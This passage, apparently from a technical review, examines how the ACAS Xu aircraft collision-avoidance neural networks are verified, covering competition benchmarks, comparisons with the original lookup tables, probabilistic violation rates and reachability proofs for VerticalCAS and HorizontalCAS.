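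Two benchmarks address this problem directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as ReLU networks. The other, SoundnessBench, includes deliberately planted counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only incorrect result was on that benchmark.

The ACAS Xu answers look reliable. Five tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum) proved the same 139 instances, and the other 47 have counterexamples that passed the check. The five tools share some techniques, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent proofs, but nnenum's star sets differ considerably from alpha-beta-CROWN's linear bounds. PyRAT's developers also claim that its proofs are sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU, and its 2026 entry used a machine with a GPU.

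### Does a good score here predict one elsewhere?

The image classifiers in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark have 3,072 inputs and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, compared with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters for a prototype network. A newer benchmark, called Challenging Certified Training, contains 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen to include some that alpha-beta-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds. The table gives the share of instances each tool solved in 2026:

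| Tool | ACAS Xu | CIFAR-100 | Challenging Certified Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 79% | 55% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 60% | 27% |
| CORA | 99% | None | None |
| NeuralSAT | 98% | 69% | 33% |
| Bright | 96% | 61% | Not entered |
| ACT | 96% | 25% | None |
| NNV | 95% | 53% | 5% |
| n2v | 63% | 16% | 7% |
| SuperSimple | 49% | 17% | 18% |

The tools rank in a similar order on ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100. Among the nine that solved anything on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Including CORA, which solved nothing on CIFAR-100, lowers it to about 0.62. The differences between scores are much less similar. Eight of the ten tools in the table solved at least 95 per cent of ACAS Xu, but those eight solved anywhere from zero to 80 per cent of CIFAR-100. A poor score on ACAS Xu is therefore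 a bad sign for a general-purpose verifier, but a perfect score is little help in predicting how it will do on large networks.

Results on ACAS Xu do not always generalise, even to other small networks. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether a controller for a simulated quadrotor is stable, using a network with only six inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while PyRAT solved 8, all by finding counterexamples. The time limit was shorter than for ACAS Xu, at about 27 seconds, but PyRAT usually needed less than two seconds on ACAS Xu. The three leading tools also tied on the original ACAS Xu benchmark but not on its isomorphic variant.

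The way a network is written down matters as well. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by replacing neurons that never switch within the region. A neuron that always passes on its input x could, for instance, be replaced by

$$x = c + \max(0,\, x - c) - \max(0,\, c - x)$$

With c in the middle of the range of x, a verifier has to handle two undecided ReLUs instead of none. The 2026 competition used 120 instances from this project, some original and some rewritten, drawn from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. PyRAT solved 78 per cent of them and NNV 48 per cent. Because the instances were mixed, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the rewriting, but fast proofs on the published networks clearly depend partly on how training happened to arrange their neurons.

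The 186 instances are also less varied than one might expect from their number. All 45 networks have the same architecture and come from the same table, and four properties account for 180 of the instances. Some newer benchmarks generate new instances from a random seed, and Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. The ACAS Xu instances never change, so teams can still tune their tools to them despite this rule.

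All ten properties use boxes, or pairs of boxes, as input regions, which poorly fit many questions about collisions. An intruder flying exactly opposite to the ownship's heading will pass within 500 ft to the side when ρ sin θ is less than 500. At a range of 1,500 ft this allows angles up to 0.34 radians, but at 15,000 ft only up to 0.033. A single box that covers both ranges and the wider angle also includes intruders that would pass 5,000 ft away. Many small boxes could follow the true shape more closely, but would require many more queries. The competition's original file format could not express linear conditions that tie inputs together, or properties that involve several runs of a network. Its 2026 successor can, but the ten ACAS Xu properties still cover one decision at a time and leave out the aircraft's motion.

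### Reasons to keep using it

Many image benchmarks test whether a network keeps its label when every pixel can change by up to a small amount. Such changes are easy to specify but rarely match anything that happens to a camera. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 per cent of undisturbed images correctly, so proving them robust would not make them fit for use. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, does use physical camera movements, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu properties describe situations a pilot would recognise, with ranges in feet and speeds in feet per second, although several cover encounters in which no advice could help.

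Networks with few inputs are also common in control, where a few numbers often describe a machine's state. Several other competition benchmarks have two to six inputs. One of these is for an aircraft taxiing system, and nine tools solved every instance of it. Verifiers that split inputs are useful for such systems even if they never scale to networks that take photographs as input.

Smaller networks can be harder to verify than larger ones. SuperSimple, a verifier that never splits a problem into cases, solved 149 of 150 instances on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but fewer than half of the instances on the much smaller ACAS Xu networks. This suggests that ACAS Xu still tests whether a verifier can split problems efficiently.

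Because the benchmark's networks and properties have not changed since 2017, researchers can compare a new tool directly with Reluplex. They also have a trusted answer for every instance, which makes the benchmark a good regression test. A developer can run all 186 instances in an afternoon, compare each answer with the known one and run the network on every reported counterexample. That last step could have exposed the bug in Agate's counterexamples before the competition did.

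## Comparing the networks and the properties with the original tables

A counterexample proves that a network violates a written property, but it doesn't show why. The network may approximate the table badly, the table itself may violate the property, or the property may require something that a good collision avoidance system shouldn't do. Checking the table can expose an approximation error. If the table also violates the property, someone who knows aviation has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

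Property 8 is the clearest case. The table disagreed with N₂,₉ on the counterexample that Reluplex found, so the fault was in the network.

Property 2 is harder to interpret. A network violates it by giving COC the worst of the five scores when a slow intruder is more than nine nautical miles away, so the aircraft receives a turn advisory. Even if the two aircraft flew straight at each other at the highest speeds in the region, they would need 44 seconds to meet, and most intruders in the region are not on a collision course. A violation is therefore a needless alert, although papers on verification routinely call such inputs "unsafe".

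### Storing a table as yes-or-no questions

To compare properties with tables, someone needs a way to search hundreds of millions of table entries. Boniol and colleagues did this with binary decision diagrams, the branching structure of yes-or-no questions mentioned in the first section. An invented table with four ranges and two sides shows the idea:

| Range | Code | Intruder on the left | Intruder on the right |
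|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 00 | Turn right | Turn left |
| 4,000 ft | 01 | Turn right | Turn left |
| 8,000 ft | 11 | COC | COC |
| 16,000 ft | 10 | COC | COC |

The first test in the diagram is whether the first digit of the code is 1. If it is, the advisory is COC. If not, the advisory depends on which side the intruder is on. The second digit makes no difference, so the diagram omits it. These two tests reproduce all eight entries exactly.

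The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. If the question about the side came first, the question about the range would have to appear in both branches, making three questions in total. For the table whose previous advisory is strong right, reordering the questions with software reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The codes can also simplify the diagram because they form a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in only one digit. If some advisory applied only at 4,000 and 8,000 ft, the diagram could pick out both values by testing only the second digit. In ordinary binary, their codes would be 01 and 10, and the diagram would need to test both digits.

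Each state in the real tables takes 30 binary digits to describe. Four of the five advisories have their own diagram, which outputs yes or no, and the fifth applies whenever the other four don't. Boniol and colleagues turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

Checking a property then means combining a diagram of the states in the property's region with a diagram of the states where the table gives an advisory that the property forbids. If no state belongs to both, the property holds. Otherwise, every shared state is a counterexample.

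The regions don't have to be boxes. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is directly behind, at least 8,500 ft away and no faster than the ownship. The last condition compares two inputs, so the region isn't a box. All five tables satisfy the property. The article describes the intruder as approaching, but an aircraft that is directly behind and no faster can't catch up, so the property is an easy one to satisfy.

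### How often the networks match the tables

Boniol and colleagues also ran five of the prototype networks, the first one for each previous advisory, on the states in the tables. They counted separately the states where the table advises COC and those where it advises a turn:

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.8% | 57.4% |
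| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are far below the 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues reported for turn advisories with their single large network. The two studies used different tables, so the gap does not by itself show that the small networks are poor copies.

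The prototype networks date from about 2016, while Boniol and colleagues cite the standard of December 2020 for the system they describe. The size of the tables is stronger evidence that they differ. *DeepSafe* (2017), which tested whether a prototype network gives consistent advice within groups of similar inputs, had 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one network. For all 45 networks, that makes just under 120 million, the size of the early table. The tables in the 2026 study have 41 ranges, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed, which makes 8,979,984 states for each value of tau, more than three times the number of inputs in *DeepSafe*. The early grid can't have used 39 values for either angle, because 2,662,704 is not divisible by 39.

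Some of the disagreement must therefore come from testing the networks at points they were never trained on, and some probably comes from changes to the logic between versions. The study can't separate these causes from compression error.

Part of the mismatch still comes from the networks themselves. The tables for left and right turns are nearly mirror images, so a change of table should affect the weak-left and weak-right networks about equally. On COC states, however, one network matches its table 96.6 per cent of the time and the other 92.3 per cent. This difference most likely comes from training.

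The agreement rates also count every mismatch equally, whether the network advises weak left, COC or a right turn instead of strong left. The article does not break the mismatches down by type, so the 43 per cent of turn states on which N₁,₁ disagrees could include many missed alerts or only a few.

### Which properties the tables satisfy

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten original properties on every table to which they apply. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five. The others gave these results, with the results for the networks alongside:

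| Property | Networks | COC table | Weak left table | Weak right table | Strong left table | Strong right table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds on all 45 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Fails on most | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Holds on N₁,₁ | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 7 | Fails on N₁,₉ | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 8 | Fails on N₂,₉ | – | Holds | – | – | – |

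The article concludes that several properties that Reluplex had verified on networks do not hold on the tables. When the tables compared have the same previous advisory as the tested networks, only property 1 was verified on the networks but fails on the tables. Reluplex found violations of properties 2 and 8 and timed out on property 7. It proved property 5 on one network, whose previous advisory was COC, and the COC table also satisfies that property.

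Even the result for property 1 is doubtful, because properties 1 and 2 are about the score of COC and the diagrams store only the chosen advisory. The group doesn't explain in the article how it expressed the two properties. They cover the same region, and their results are identical on all five tables. That would happen if the group had tested both as "the table advises COC", which neither property requires.

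The scale of the scores also makes a change in the property the more likely explanation. Julian and colleagues rescaled the table before training so that the scores averaged zero and spanned one unit from lowest to highest. Every score was therefore within one unit of the average. Property 1's threshold of 1,500 becomes about 3.99 on the published networks' scale. If they rescaled the scores for those networks in the same way, the early table could not have violated property 1 anywhere. A violation in the later tables would require scores on a very different scale.

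If the group did test for COC, the failures mean that the tables sometimes advise a turn for a distant, slow intruder, which would be a nuisance alert. This would be strange, because tables that advise starting a turn after COC would normally be expected to advise continuing it after a weak turn, and the two weak-turn tables pass.

Property 5 fails only after a right turn, a case Reluplex never tested. In the region the property covers, the aircraft are already too close for any advisory to help, so it matters little that the table sometimes chooses an advisory other than strong right.

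Properties 7 and 8 show the opposite pattern. The table satisfies them, but the networks don't. The early table also disagreed with the network on property 8, so both versions of the table point to a network error. Only the later table is available for property 7, but it suggests that N₁,₉ is wrong too.

The same property fails on the tables for weak left and weak right. After a weak turn, these tables sometimes give a strong one despite a large vertical separation. This could be a flaw in the tables, or the property could be too strict outside the single network it was written for. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the operational properties should count as the ground truth.

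### What grid points can settle

The original properties cover continuous regions, while a table has entries only at grid points. A finite check of the table can still be enough, because the system reads the entry nearest to the current state. But the check has to include every grid point that is nearest to some state in the region, even if the point itself is outside the region.

Suppose a grid has points at ranges of 1,400 and 1,900 ft and none in between. Property 3 covers ranges from 1,500 to 1,800 ft, so its region contains no grid points, although every state in the region uses one of those two entries. A check restricted to grid points inside the region would report that the property holds without examining any entries.

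The article doesn't describe how the group converted each property's limits into grid values. Where a property fails on some table, its region must have contained at least one grid point. The passes on properties 3 and 4 are less certain because their regions may have contained no grid points. Both cover only 300 ft of range and about 7 degrees of θ, and if the 39 angles are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are more than 9 degrees apart.

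The group also does not state which values of tau it checked, but it must have limited them for property 7. The COC table passes property 5, so it advises strong right in at least one state at close range. Property 7 forbids strong turns at every range and angle, so the table could pass it only if the check left out the values of tau at which the table advises strong right.

None of this helps with a network, because its scores can change between grid points. A network could match the table at every grid point and still violate a property between them.

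### Measuring how much of a region violates property 2

A verifier gives the same answer whether one input in a region violates the property or nearly all of them do. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proposed measuring the violation rate, the share of inputs in the region that violate the property. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If none violates it, the rate in that box is zero. If none satisfies it, the rate is 100 per cent. Otherwise, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half.

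On a two-input example with inputs rounded to two decimal places, exact counting finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7 per cent. Counting violations is believed to be even harder than finding one, and the exact method soon becomes too slow. For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues repeatedly cut the input region at the median of sampled violations, keeping one side at random each time. They then count the violations in the remaining region exactly and scale the count up to the full region. The result is a lower bound on the violation rate that is correct with high probability.

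In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed lower and upper bounds on the violation rate for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Their method divides the input region into boxes and uses linear bounds to prove that some boxes contain only violations and others contain none. The total probability of the boxes with only violations is a lower bound on the violation rate, and one minus the total probability of the boxes with none is an upper bound. To avoid unnecessary boxes, the method chooses where to cut by fitting a decision tree to inputs sampled near the boundary between the two outcomes.

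They compared this method with ProbStar, an earlier tool that adds probabilities to star sets. The figures below are violation rates, calculated from the safe probabilities in the article:

| Network | Li and colleagues | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0.0–1.5% | 0.3–6.6% |
| N₂,₂ | 0.8–7.6% | 2.0–10.7% |
| N₂,₉ | 0.0–4.6% | 0.0–12.0% |
| N₃,₁ | 2.8–7.7% | 3.1–8.6% |
| N₃,₆ | 1.8–8.5% | 2.1–12.0% |
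| N₃,₇ | 0.0–7.6% | 0.2–8.8% |
| N₄,₁ | 0.0–3.8% | 0.1–8.5% |
| N₄,₇ | 2.1–8.7% | 2.1–12.1% |
| N₅,₃ | 0.0–2.7% | 0.0–4.6% |

The new method's ranges are narrower, but ProbStar's lower limits are at least as high on every network. If both tools are right, the true rate lies where their ranges overlap, which for N₂,₂ is between 2.0 and 7.6 per cent. The rate is below 9 per cent on all nine networks, and it applies to a region that makes up only about one part in 5,000 of a network's inputs.

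These rates depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. Li and colleagues' description of the ACAS Xu experiment doesn't give the mean or spread of their distribution, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) weights every input in the region equally. Neither choice comes from a model of real air traffic, so the rates are not probabilities of a needless alert in flight.

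### Three versions of one property

It isn't always clear which property such studies measured. The original property 2 forbids COC from having the highest score, which is the worst. *SpecRepair* (2021) correctly requires COC's score to be no higher than the highest of the other four scores.

Li and colleagues describe the reverse property, in which the network must not choose COC and an output is unsafe when COC has the lowest score. Under that definition, the correct response to a distant, slow intruder would count as a violation. Their results don't fit this definition. N₁,₆ is the network for a previous advisory of COC and a tau of 40 seconds, so it should advise COC for nearly all of these intruders, and its violation rate should be close to 100 per cent. The reported rate is at most 1.5 per cent, which suggests that the program tested the original property and only the description is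 wrong. N₁,₆ is also not among the 36 networks for which the property was written.

The 2024 branch-and-bound paper has a subtler problem. It defines a violation with the formula

$$g = \max(y_1, \dots, y_5) - y_1 < 0$$

where y₁ is the score of COC. The maximum includes y₁ itself, so g can never be negative, and no network could violate the property as printed. The paper then rewrites the condition as −g ≥ 0, which is not equivalent. Since g is never negative, −g ≥ 0 means that g is zero, which happens exactly when COC has the highest score. The second form is therefore the original property, and a program based on it would measure the right thing. The paper also swaps two digits in the range limit (55,947.961 instead of 55,947.691), a difference of about three inches.

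### Why COC might rank last

COC may rank last because the early table penalizes it by at least 15 points after a turn when the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. The networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory can't explain that ranking.

Julian and colleagues show that this penalty reaches far from the ownship, where the score of COC is otherwise close to zero. If the turns score better than COC at the same distance, COC also ranks last in the original table, and a network that violates property 2 there reproduces the table accurately.

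This could affect roughly 2 per cent of the region, a share similar to several of the measured violation rates. At 58,000 ft, a nearly stationary intruder will pass within 4,000 ft if it lies within about 4 degrees of straight ahead, a range that covers 2.2 per cent of all directions.

But the penalty can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't apply when the previous advisory was COC, yet property 2 fails on five of the nine networks for that case. Violation rates also differ between networks, which suggests that training plays a part. Li and colleagues measured a second set of networks, trained to imitate the published ones but with a different activation function. N₃,₁ has a violation rate of at least 2.8 per cent, while the rate for its imitation is at most 1.4 per cent.

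The scores in the early table would settle the matter, but that table is not public. The diagrams of the later tables don't include scores, so they can't be used for this.

### Small, exact and without scores

The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with 944 megabytes for each original. All five together need about 12 megabytes, which is five times as much as the 45 networks but a tenth of the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered small enough for older avionics. If the system needed only the chosen advisory, there would be little reason to accept a network's errors to save memory.

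The comparison with 944 megabytes overstates how compact the diagrams are, because the original tables store five scores for every state. Three bits are enough to identify one of five advisories, so a plain list of advisories would take about 34 megabytes per table. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than that list, compared with 340 to 520 times smaller than the original tables.

Boniol and colleagues also report that the diagrams run faster than the networks. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average and a network took 1.58, while on a small BeagleBone Green board the averages were 7.4 and 514 microseconds. At least one measurement is flawed, because the shortest time for a network on the desktop is 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications that every evaluation requires.

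The diagrams' main limitation is that they omit the scores. ACAS Xu combines the scores for each intruder when there are several, so Boniol and colleagues say their diagrams support only encounters with a single intruder. They estimate that storing the lowest score would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

The restriction may go further than that, because even for one intruder the system combines the scores for several guesses at the true state. Suppose there are three equally likely guesses with these invented costs:

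| Guess | Cost of COC | Cost of turning | Advisory for this guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | COC |
| Second | 1 | 2 | COC |
| Third | 20 | 5 | Turn |
| Total | 22 | 9 | Turn |

The totals favour a turn because COC would be very dangerous if the third guess were right. A diagram returns only the last column for each guess, and a majority vote would choose COC. The diagram reproduces the table exactly when the state is known, but it may not reproduce the advice of a system that is uncertain about the state. The online costs that engineers use to adjust the scores in flight would not work with a diagram either.

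### Properties inferred from the network

The original ten properties came from people who knew how the system should behave, whereas DeepSafe starts from data. It sorted the labelled inputs of one prototype network into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input, then used Reluplex to look for inputs whose advisory differed from that of their cluster. It found such inputs in six clusters. ACAS Xu experts dismissed these as borderline or short-range cases of little importance, so a person still had to judge whether a violation mattered.

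*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that derives properties from the network itself. The tool runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in a chosen layer are active, and fits a decision tree that predicts the output from this record. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if these three neurons are active and these two are not, the output is a 5". The tool then uses Marabou to check whether the rule holds for every input in a region that covers the examples.

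Rules can also limit the neurons' values, not just record whether they are active. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule based on values covered 78 per cent of the test images of one digit and made no mistakes on the test set. A rule based only on which neurons are active covered 18 per cent of the images of another digit and was right about 95 per cent of the time. The proofs may cover much less, because if Marabou can't prove a rule for the whole region, the tool narrows the region, eventually to a single input. The rule always holds for that input, so a proof means little unless we know the size of its region.

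An inferred rule describes what a network does, even if that behaviour is wrong. For example, Marabou could prove rules inferred from a network that consistently turned towards intruders. If Prophecy is given the right answers, it can also look for activation patterns that separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. For a collision avoidance network, those answers could come from the original table, and the resulting rules might show in which kinds of encounter the network differs from the table.

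## Proving safety forwards with aircraft motion included

Each of the ten original properties covers a single decision, but an encounter can involve dozens, so proving all ten doesn't rule out an NMAC. A proof that the aircraft never get too close must also include their motion.

### One second of the closed loop

Suppose the ownship is at the origin and flies along the x-axis, so that an intruder at range ρ and angle θ is at x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ. The ownship turns left at u radians per second, and the intruder flies straight. In a slightly simplified form of the equations that Julian and Kochenderfer use, the intruder's position relative to the ownship one second later is

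$$x' = x + v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own}\frac{\sin u}{u}, \qquad y' = y + v_{int}\sin\psi - v_{own}\frac{1-\cos u}{u}$$

When u is zero, the two fractions become 1 and 0. The ownship's heading has changed by u, so the next inputs are

$$\rho' = \sqrt{x'^2 + y'^2}, \quad \theta' = \arctan\frac{y'}{x'} - u, \quad \psi' = \psi - u, \quad \tau' = \max(0, \tau - 1)$$

If the previous advisory was a, the next one is whichever advisory i has the lowest score in the network for a and the new tau:

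$$a' = \arg\min_i \; N_{a,\tau'}(\rho', \theta', \psi', v_{own}, v_{int})_i$$

Take an intruder 8,000 ft straight ahead and at the same altitude, flying towards the ownship at 600 ft/s while the ownship flies at 700 ft/s. If N₁,₁ advises strong left, u is 3 degrees, or 0.052 radians, per second. In one second the ownship moves 699.7 ft forwards and 18.3 ft to the left, and the inputs change as follows:

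| | Before | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Range ρ | 8,000 ft | 6,700 ft |
| Angle θ | 0° | −3.2° |
| Relative heading ψ | 180° | 177° |
| Network that decides | N₁,₁ | N₄,₁ |

If N₄,₁ then advises strong right, the ownship returns to its original heading, 37 ft to the left of its original course. A system that kept alternating like this would never violate property 3, which forbids only COC. But the aircraft meet after about six seconds, and by then the ownship has moved only 110 ft sideways.

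### Advisories that leave a way out

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Sharma and colleagues first work out which advisories are safe in each state, then check that the network never gives an unsafe one when a safe one exists. This avoids tracking whole encounters. They apply the method to VerticalCAS, where the geometry is simple because the advisories concern climbing and descending.

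Suppose the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. The pilot accelerates upwards at a (a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s²) until the aircraft reaches the target rate w. If it starts with a vertical rate of v, its height gain after t seconds is

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + vt & \text{before it reaches } w \\[4pt] wt - \dfrac{(w-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

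An ownship that starts in level flight gains 86 ft in five seconds and 111 ft in six. If an intruder is flying level at the same altitude, the climb avoids an NMAC when the aircraft take six seconds to lose horizontal separation, but not when they take five. The network's inputs don't include the horizontal closing speed, so the group assumes the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation once they lose it.

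The group checks whether advisories are "safeable", a condition Jeannin and colleagues developed in 2017 for checking the tables. An advisory is safeable if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder afterwards, either by strengthening the manoeuvre or by reversing it. Requiring every advisory to be safe on its own would be too strict, because the system can issue a different one a second later. If the encounter starts in a safeable state and the system always gives a safeable advisory when there is one, no NMAC can follow. Safety can therefore be proved by checking single decisions, which Reluplex can do, rather than whole encounters.

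The boundaries of these regions are parabolas, but Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, so the group replaced the curves with straight segments, always erring towards a larger unsafe region. They also divided the ownship's vertical rates into 100 narrow ranges. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples.

In about two thirds of them (2,605), the network advised COC although another advisory would have kept the aircraft safe. In some of these, the intruder was close and a collision was imminent.

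Many of the others come from the requirement itself. When time is short, a climb may be safeable only if the intruder is below a certain altitude, and a descent only if it is above it. At the shortest warning time for which either works, these two regions meet at a single point. The network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. The group suggested checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, so that the network would not have to switch at an exact point.

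A counterexample here also shows that the network gives a bad advisory in some state. Because it is not a complete flight path, it does not show that an encounter starting far away would ever reach that state.

### Following every cell

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, follow the encounter itself. They divide the state space into small boxes, called cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory the network can give somewhere in each cell. If A_c is the set of advisories possible in cell c, and g(c, a) is the region the aircraft can reach from c in one second under advisory a, then the reachable cells grow according to

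$$R_{t+1} = \{\, c' : c' \text{ overlaps } g(c,a) \text{ for some } c \in R_t,\; a \in A_c \,\}$$

The calculation starts with every cell where an encounter can begin. If no NMAC cell ever becomes reachable, the system is safe under the assumed motion. The proof can also cover unlimited time, because once the set of reachable cells stops changing from one second to the next, it will never change again.

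The weakness is that the set contains states that no aircraft can actually reach. Suppose an intruder is between 1,000 and 1,100 ft away and approaches at 130 ft/s for three seconds. The analysis has to include every cell that the moving interval touches:

| Time | True range | With 100 ft cells | With 50 ft cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000–1,100 ft | 1,000–1,100 ft | 1,000–1,100 ft |
| 1 s | 870–970 ft | 800–1,000 ft | 850–1,000 ft |
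| 2 s | 740–840 ft | 600–900 ft | 700–900 ft |
| 3 s | 610–710 ft | 400–800 ft | 550–800 ft |

With the larger cells, the analysis finds a possible NMAC even though the intruder never comes closer than 610 ft. Halving the cell size halves the error, which is enough to prove safety, but in three dimensions it requires eight times as many cells.

The analysis also introduces error when the network advises left in one part of a cell and right in another. The analysis then allows both advisories everywhere in the cell, so it includes flight paths that could never occur.

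Julian and Kochenderfer measured the effect on the mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They proved that the car always reaches the top if disturbances stay below 0.25 on the scale of its engine's power. In simulations where disturbances always opposed the engine, the car succeeded up to 0.5, and part of the gap between these limits comes from the over-approximation.

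### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

The first VerticalCAS proof used 3.65 million cells across the nine networks and took Reluplex 175 CPU-hours. It covers encounters that start 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with the intruder in level flight. It assumes that pilots respond at once and, for the milder advisories, accelerate at between a quarter and a third of gravity, and it fails if the upper limit is raised to half of gravity.

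For their later study, Julian and Kochenderfer trained slightly larger networks and divided the altitudes more finely. The number of queries rose from 32.8 million to 52.5 million, but ReluVal answered them all in 5.5 CPU-hours. They then tested how much the pilot's acceleration could vary. If the pilot accelerates exactly as expected, the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. With a variation of 5 ft/s² in either direction, they are at least 101 ft apart, just outside the NMAC limit, but at 6 ft/s² the proof fails.

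A variation of 5 ft/s² covers every acceleration that the designers of VerticalCAS assumed for climbs and descents. It doesn't cover all those they assumed for COC, where the proof allows up to 8 ft/s² and the design up to 10.7 ft/s². The designers could give unlikely accelerations a low probability, but a reachability proof must hold for every acceleration it allows. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also uses networks from the VerticalCAS repository, but seeks guarantees about probabilities instead.

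HorizontalCAS was much harder to verify. Turning couples the variables, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks that take x and y as inputs instead of range and angle. They used 74.1 million cells, with headings divided into one-degree intervals. Checking five advisories in each cell for each of the 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

The result is a proof that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally once they have lost vertical separation. The intruder may start anywhere on the edge of the sensing range, with any heading. But the proof covers only one speed for each aircraft, and it assumes that the intruder never turns and that the ownship follows each advisory exactly. It also sets strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second, faster than the 3 degrees per second in the middle of the range that HorizontalCAS was designed for.

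Despite the margin of 1,046 ft, the proof fails if the aircraft may deviate even slightly from these turn rates. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks alert more often, and the proof then holds with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The HorizontalCAS design allows the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second.

The analysis also checks the aircraft's positions only once per second, so in principle it could miss an NMAC between checks. This cannot happen in the basic HorizontalCAS proof. The two speeds add up to 385 ft/s, and every moment is within half a second of a check, so the distance can fall at most 193 ft below 1,046 ft. The margin in the one-foot VerticalCAS proof is too small for the same argument.

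### Faster intruders, slow pilots and poor sensors

The HorizontalCAS proof uses speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. When Julian and Kochenderfer made the speeds equal, they could not prove safety. They explain that the method fails in general when the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the ownship, because the intruder could then chase the ownship into an NMAC. A real intruder is unlikely to do this, but it may well be faster than the ownship.

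Safety also depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. TCAS allows five seconds for this in its projections. Julian and Kochenderfer tested a delay of up to three seconds in VerticalCAS by letting the pilot follow any of the last few advisories, and NMACs became reachable. Suppose the ownship is just below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the system now advises a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. This can repeat until an NMAC occurs.

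A rule that allows only one reversal per encounter restored the proof. The rule is conventional code outside the network, so the proof holds for the network and the rule together. Julian and Kochenderfer do not report a test of pilot delay for HorizontalCAS.

The study also tested sensor error, by expanding each cell by 5 per cent of its distance from the ownship. ReluVal took about a hundred times longer, and the analysis could not prove safety. In many of the enlarged cells, the networks could advise strong left or strong right whatever the previous advisory was, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. These results do not support the suggestion in the study's introduction that the systems are safe with sensor error.

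HorizontalCAS may also fail to notice an intruder, or ignore it for a while because of another aircraft. The proof still holds if HorizontalCAS first reacts when the intruder reaches a circle that passes through the points 11,600 ft directly ahead of its own aircraft and 2,000 ft directly behind it. When Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the distance ahead to 10,000 ft, an NMAC became reachable.

### The prototype networks from 8,000 feet

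None of this applies to the 45 prototype networks, which have five inputs and accept a wide range of speeds. Dividing their whole input space as finely as HorizontalCAS's would take far more than 74 million cells. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Arthur Clavière and colleagues instead start from a limited set of encounters and compute only the states that can follow from them.

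Clavière and colleagues consider the moment when the ownship first detects an intruder 8,000 ft away. The aircraft are at the same altitude, so only the five networks for a tau of zero are involved. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s. The intruder can start anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, with any heading that takes it inside. They divide the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 slices, which gives 198,764 starting boxes.

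For each box, the program computed bounds on the aircraft's motion throughout the next second. ReluVal then bounded the scores to find which advisories were possible. Each possible advisory produced a new box, and the program merged similar boxes whenever there were more than five. A starting box was safe if the intruder left the circle again within 20 seconds and no box along the way touched the 500 ft collision zone. When a proof failed, the program cut the starting box into eight parts and tried again, up to twice.

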